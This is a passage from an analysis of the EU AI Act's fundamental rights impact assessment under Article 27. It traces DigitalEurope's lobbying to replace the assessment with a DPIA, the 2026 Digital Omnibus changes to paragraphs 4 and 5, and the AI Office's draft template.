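A supermarket chain that uses software to rank CVs would have needed a FRIA under Article 29a. It would have had to consult representatives of applicants, such as trade unions and equality bodies, and could not have used the software without a mitigation plan. Under Article 27 it has no such duty. Its applicants must rely on the provider's risk assessment, and on a DPIA if the chain has to carry one out. Eurocadres had warned of roughly this outcome.

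A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must carry out a FRIA under both texts. Article 27 drops the consultation requirement but makes the bank send its results to the authority. Neither text requires an ordinary bank to publish a summary of its FRIA. Under Article 27, the bank needs no FRIA when it uses AI to recruit staff or to detect financial fraud, which Annex III does not treat as credit scoring.

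Article 29a and Article 27 also both cover a city council that uses AI to decide who gets benefits. Either way, the council must publish a summary, so residents can at least find out that the system exists. The two articles differ most if the council cannot find a way to protect honest claimants from wrongly losing their income. Article 29a would have prohibited it from using the system, while Article 27 requires it to explain what it will do when that happens.

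The private hospital is the hardest case. Neither Article 29a nor Article 27 requires it to carry out an FRIA for AI that is high-risk only as a medical device. But Annex III lists software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. Article 29a would have required an FRIA from any hospital using that software, while Article 27 requires one from a private hospital only if it provides public services. Recital 96 gives healthcare as an example of an area where private entities provide such services, so a hospital that treats patients for the public health system is probably covered, but a clinic that treats only paying customers might not be.

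Article 27 applies to the deployer as an organisation, so on a literal reading a hospital it covers needs a FRIA even for software that ranks applicants for jobs as nurses or accountants, while the supermarket chain could use the same software without one.

### Reactions to the compromise

Supporters of the FRIA first welcomed its survival. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, attributed the mandatory assessment to "intense advocacy efforts" by civil society. The Socialists and Democrats, Benifei's group in the Parliament, claimed a crucial role for themselves in their announcement, *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies using high-risk AI would have to carry out a FRIA, which is true of only some companies. EDRi was more cautious and wrote that it was "too soon to celebrate".

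By April 2024 the coalition had become more critical. AlgorithmWatch (2024) published a letter describing "many missed opportunities" in the Act as a whole. In 2025 two reports examined more closely what Article 27 would mean in practice.

In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, written for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) describe the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. They fear that deployers will treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and recommend that affected people and outside experts take part and be able to argue against using a system at all.

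One of their examples is RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service has used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The results inform decisions on temporary release and parole. For years the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences, and outside audits found that the system tended to overstate the risk. Under Article 27, a prison service that introduced a similar system would have to carry out a FRIA. But it would probably register the system in the closed section of the database, so prisoners could still be unaware of it.

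In its own report, ENNHRI welcomed Article 27 but asked the Commission for guidance on several points, including which private entities provide public services. It wanted deployers to publish their findings, since people cannot challenge a decision effectively without the relevant information. It also worried that organisations would leave the FRIA to their data protection officers, who may know little about rights other than data protection.

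ENNHRI's report gives two reasons to expect some benefit from the duty. First, Rotterdam used the Dutch human rights assessment on a fraud detection system and concluded that it should not use the system, because of doubts about transparency and legality. So a self-assessment can stop a project, at least when the organisation takes it seriously. Second, at least 15 member states had given their human rights institutions the power to request documents under Article 77 of the Act. Such an institution may be able to obtain an unpublished FRIA from a bank, which would provide some of the evidence that Equinet and ENNHRI asked for in 2023.

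Several scholars also see value in the FRIA. Mantelero argues that it makes deployers consider each right on its own terms, while DPIAs tend to discuss other rights in data protection categories. Lasek-Markey and Hogan consider the FRIA's broad coverage of rights a distinctive feature of EU law, though they expect it to have serious limitations in practice.

Gill-Pedro makes the most ambitious case, arguing that Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' obligations and so leaves member states very little room to add to them. He concludes that a public authority can carry out a more thorough FRIA than the Act requires, or decide not to use a system, without unlawfully restricting trade. He compares such decisions to national rules on how shops sell goods, which generally fall outside EU free movement law.

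If he is right, a city could restore the consultation, the mitigation plan and the rule against using a system without one. But this would be voluntary, and the authorities most likely to do it are probably those that least need a legal duty. His argument also focuses mainly on public bodies, so it does little for people who apply for jobs at private companies.

### What DigitalEurope obtained

DigitalEurope failed to get the FRIA rejected. Banks among its members must carry one out for credit scoring and send the results to an authority.

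Otherwise the compromise was much closer to what DigitalEurope wanted than Article 29a was. It exempts most private companies, including those that use AI only to recruit or manage staff. It dropped the consultation and the ban on using a system without a mitigation plan. Paragraph 4 largely meets DigitalEurope's fallback request that deployers be able to combine assessments. The final Article 6 also takes into account whether a system materially influences decisions, as DigitalEurope had asked.

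However, Agence Europe, Euractiv and Wolters Kluwer do not attribute these changes to DigitalEurope in their accounts of the negotiations, and the timing suggests other causes. The Council's draft contained no FRIA and already focused on a system's role in decisions. In July, Spain was already considering dropping the six-week consultation. If the options limited to public authorities were in the paper of 13 October, they also predate DigitalEurope's paper by three days. The Council justified those options by citing the due diligence directive. DigitalEurope, Bitkom and other associations that opposed the FRIA may have influenced governments earlier or in private, but there is no public evidence that DigitalEurope brought about the result.

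The campaigners' influence is easier to trace, because Article 29a closely followed ECNL's draft. But the negotiators removed or weakened many of the features that had distinguished the Parliament's FRIA from a DPIA, so DigitalEurope's claim that the assessment is duplicative fits Article 27 better than the proposal it was originally made about.

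## The attempt to replace the assessment, 2025 to 2026

DigitalEurope tried to have the FRIA replaced before anyone had to carry one out. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 27, which requires the assessment, was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing to simplify EU digital law, which gave DigitalEurope a second chance to remove the duty.

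### The paper of June 2025

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a paper of 4 June, asks for three changes:

- Organisations should carry out a DPIA under the GDPR instead of a FRIA.
- They should no longer have to notify an authority of the results.
- The AI Office should not develop a separate questionnaire.

DigitalEurope had earlier called the FRIA "merely duplicative", but it now accepted that the FRIA and the DPIA "differ in focus", since a FRIA examines the AI system as a whole and a DPIA examines the processing of personal data. However, it argued that their concerns overlap in practice and that doing both would burden public authorities and companies. As in 2023, it did not estimate the cost.

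The concession weakens the case for replacement. If a DPIA covers only part of what a FRIA covers, the overlap is a good reason to let deployers write the common part once, but not to drop the rest. Replacement would also leave any Annex III system that processes no personal data without an assessment, although there are probably few such systems.

The paper also wrongly states that Article 27 requires providers to conduct FRIAs, when the duty falls on deployers. One of its footnotes is more accurate, and mentions private entities that provide public services and deployers of certain Annex III systems. The mistake makes the FRIA look like a repeat of the risk assessment that providers already carry out under Article 9.

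DIGITALEUROPE proposed that "the relevant deployers and providers" conduct a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but the GDPR gives that task to the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. When a council buys software to check benefit claims, the council is usually that organisation.

DigitalEurope claimed that Article 27(4) already allowed a DPIA to replace the FRIA and only needed clarifying. Under the 2024 text, however, the FRIA complemented the DPIA, so a FRIA was still required.

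Ending notification would have removed the main point on which Article 27 is stronger than the Parliament's proposal. DigitalEurope argued that the GDPR does not require notification for DPIAs, which is generally true. A bank that scores borrowers does not have to publish its FRIA, so without notification it could have kept the whole assessment to itself.

In the same paper, DigitalEurope asked the EU to abolish its database of high-risk systems, which it considered a burden and a useful source of information for attackers. Public authorities publish their FRIA summaries there. If lawmakers had accepted both requests, a council could have introduced benefits software without sending an assessment to the market surveillance authority or publishing a summary. The security concern is reasonable for police systems, but the Act already puts those in a non-public section of the database.

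### The fallback of February 2026

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. DigitalEurope's response still listed replacing the FRIA among the "additional proposals" it wanted in the law, which suggests that the Omnibus did not change the content of Article 27.

That response was DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), dated 16 February. DigitalEurope mainly asked lawmakers to pass the delay quickly as a separate law and take longer over the other changes. It argued that the rush to adopt the delay in time would otherwise leave no room to discuss those changes properly.

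The paper discusses the FRIA in two sentences near the end, under the heading "Remove low-value ancillary obligations". In the first, DigitalEurope repeats its demand to replace the FRIA with a DPIA. In the second, it says that "at the very least" the EU should streamline the two, for instance with a common template or a single assessment that removes the overlaps. DigitalEurope had made a similar fallback request in 2023. It also still judged the benefit of such obligations by safety, asking in the paper's summary for the EU to remove duplicative impact assessments and other obligations "where they add burden without improving safety".

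The fallback is a much better proposal than replacement, and dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* gives an idea of how it could work. An organisation using this 64-page form describes its project once, including the personal data, the AI system and the actors involved. It then checks separately whether it needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The shared description takes about nine pages. Much of the DPIA part is specific to data protection, such as the validity of consent and data transfers. A combined form can therefore save some repetition, but many of the questions in the two assessments still differ.

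DigitalEurope did not say whether deployers would still have to notify the authority under its single assessment. That notification matters more to the people affected than whether the deployer writes one document or two.

### Whether a DPIA would be enough

EDRi and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) objected to replacing the FRIA in October 2025. Mantelero had already given one of the main reasons for keeping it, which is that organisations tend to treat other rights in a DPIA as data protection issues.

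Suppose a bank's credit model uses postcodes and rejects many applicants from a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. In a narrow DPIA, the bank might check that the postcodes are accurate, that it may lawfully use them and that it deletes them on time. The model could pass all these checks and still discriminate. A careful DPIA would catch the discrimination, but the bank would have to think to look for it.

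A bank could write a narrow FRIA too, but the assessment's stated purpose makes it harder to justify leaving out discrimination.

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, also set out a method for FRIAs in research. He prepared it as ethics advice for the Commission's research department, and it is not official EU guidance. It covers planning and how to identify, analyse and manage risks. It also has a section on participation, which the negotiators had left out of the duty in Article 27. The advice is for people working on EU-funded projects, so it is little evidence of whether a bank or council would carry out an assessment well.

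*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland. The interviews are more direct evidence of what happens in practice than the official guidance that Lawrence-Archer relied on in 2023, though interviewees may describe their assessments as more thorough than they are.

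The agency finished its interviews and report before the Commission published its proposal. According to FRA's press release, the findings do not directly address the proposal, so the study does not evaluate DigitalEurope's plan. The agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, said of the general issue, "Simplifying regulation is welcome, but not at the expense of fundamental rights". She also argued that assessing these risks is good for business because it builds trust and creates legal certainty.

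None of this proves that DPIAs fail to protect rights other than privacy. A better test would be to collect DPIAs for systems such as credit scoring and benefit fraud detection, and check whether they identified discrimination or loss of income. Outsiders would struggle to obtain them. DigitalEurope's members could have supplied some, but its two papers cite no DPIA that served the purpose of a FRIA. There was a good case for reducing the paperwork, but without such evidence the case for abolishing the duty was weak.

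### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. On 16 June, the Parliament approved the agreed text, which replaced its March amendments (European Parliament, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

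The FRIA kept the same deployers in scope, the same six points and the same duty to notify the authority. Only paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27 changed. Under paragraph 4, as published in the Official Journal, a deployer whose DPIA already meets some of the FRIA's obligations may either refer in the FRIA to the sections of the DPIA that cover them or copy those sections into it. Paragraph 5 now requires the AI Office's template to offer both options where relevant.

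This gives DigitalEurope part of its fallback but not its main demand. The FRIA remains a separate assessment, and the deployer can use its DPIA to fill in some of it. The law's recitals do not explain the change, so it is unclear whether DigitalEurope influenced it.

How much work the change saves depends on the DPIA. If the council in the earlier benefit-fraud example has written a fairly narrow DPIA, it might be able to reuse the following:

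| Article 27 asks for | What the DPIA could supply | What the council might have to add |
|---|---|---|
| How it will use the system | A description of the data processing | How a flag leads to a stopped payment |
| How long and how often | How long it will process the data | How often it will check each claim |
| Who is likely to feel the effects | The claimants whose data it processes | Relatives who depend on a claimant's income |
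| Specific risks of harm | Leaks and inaccurate data | Rent arrears while an honest claimant appeals |
| Human oversight | Staff review, if it is listed as a safeguard | Who can overrule the software, and how quickly |
| What it will do if harm occurs | The procedure for a data breach | How claimants can complain and get their money back |

Under the amendment, a council with a thorough DPIA would have much less to add. Reducing the work for organisations that already take the DPIA seriously is a sensible way to deal with the overlap.

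However, cross-references could leave the market surveillance authority without information about the risks. The deployer must send it the results of the FRIA, but the authority may not have the DPIA. If the council writes "see section 4 of our DPIA" under the risks, the authority would need to obtain that section to learn what they are, and the amended paragraphs do not require the deployer to attach it. Copying the relevant parts into the FRIA would avoid this.

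### Other changes that affect the FRIA

The biggest change for deployers is that the FRIA now applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. According to DigitalEurope, the Commission's proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the Commission decided that enough support for compliance was available. The final law sets fixed dates, which DigitalEurope had asked for, though in a separate law.

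Some private deployers may not need a FRIA even then. The AI Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. The European Parliament and Council explained in a recital that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, the grace period also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. DigitalEurope says the grace period determines whether such systems can "continue to be used without retroactive compliance".

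On that reading, a bank could start using a credit-scoring model in 2028 without a FRIA if the provider had first sold it in 2026. The recital focuses on the provider's obligations and does not mention the FRIA, so the bank might be wrong to rely on it. But if the grace period covers deployers' assessments, it could exempt far more systems than the change to paragraph 4 affects.

Two of the other amendments could make FRIAs more useful. One extends to deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They can use such data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. The council might then be able to check lawfully whether its software flags some ethnic groups more often than others, instead of just listing discrimination as a possible risk. According to the recital, deployers'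 own actions can cause bias, which supports the argument campaigners had made since 2021.

The other change concerns Article 77, which lets equality bodies and similar institutions request documents about high-risk systems. Requests under that article now go to the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. The institutions keep any powers under other laws to ask a company directly. Since deployers must send their FRIA results to the same authority, it should already have much of what an equality body needs. If DigitalEurope had succeeded in ending this notification requirement, the authority would first have had to get the assessment from the deployer.

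DigitalEurope also failed to get the database abolished. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer register Annex III systems they consider not to be high-risk. The final law keeps this registration but requires less information. Outsiders can use it to notice, for example, that a provider has declared its recruitment tool exempt, in which case deployers of the tool may be skipping the FRIA.

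ECNL welcomed the decision to keep the FRIA, while EDRi criticised the law as a whole. These reactions are compatible because the amendment removed little from Article 27, but people whose benefits or loans depend on high-risk systems have to wait longer for any protection the article provides.

### The draft template

The AI Office published its draft template, prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes it as a set of questions that follows the structure of Article 27(1). Deployers will answer questions on the article's six points, from how they will use the system to what they will do if it causes harm. Once the template is final, they will have to use it for the FRIA and notify the authority of the results. The Commission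 also plans an online version.

The law requires the template to let deployers refer to their DPIA or include parts of it where relevant. This partly answers DigitalEurope's 2025 objection that a separate questionnaire would force companies to adapt their DPIAs to another template. A company can keep its usual DPIA format and refer to the sections it needs, though it still has to find them and add anything the DPIA doesn't cover.

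A draft explanatory notice accompanies the template and gives guidance on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do it and how it relates to the provider's obligations. ENNHRI had asked for guidance on which private entities provide public services. The template can help deployers think of harms they might have missed. In 2023 the Parliament proposed requiring consultation and banning deployers from using a system without a mitigation plan, but the negotiators left both out of the AI Act, so the template cannot impose them.

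The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December for expressions of interest. If too many volunteer, it may select a mix of uses, organisation sizes and member states. Some volunteers will probably already have a DPIA for the same system. Comparing the two documents would show what the FRIA adds in practice, which neither DigitalEurope nor its critics have been able to demonstrate.

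The consultation on the draft is open until 15 January 2027, less than 11 months before deployers have to start carrying out FRIAs.
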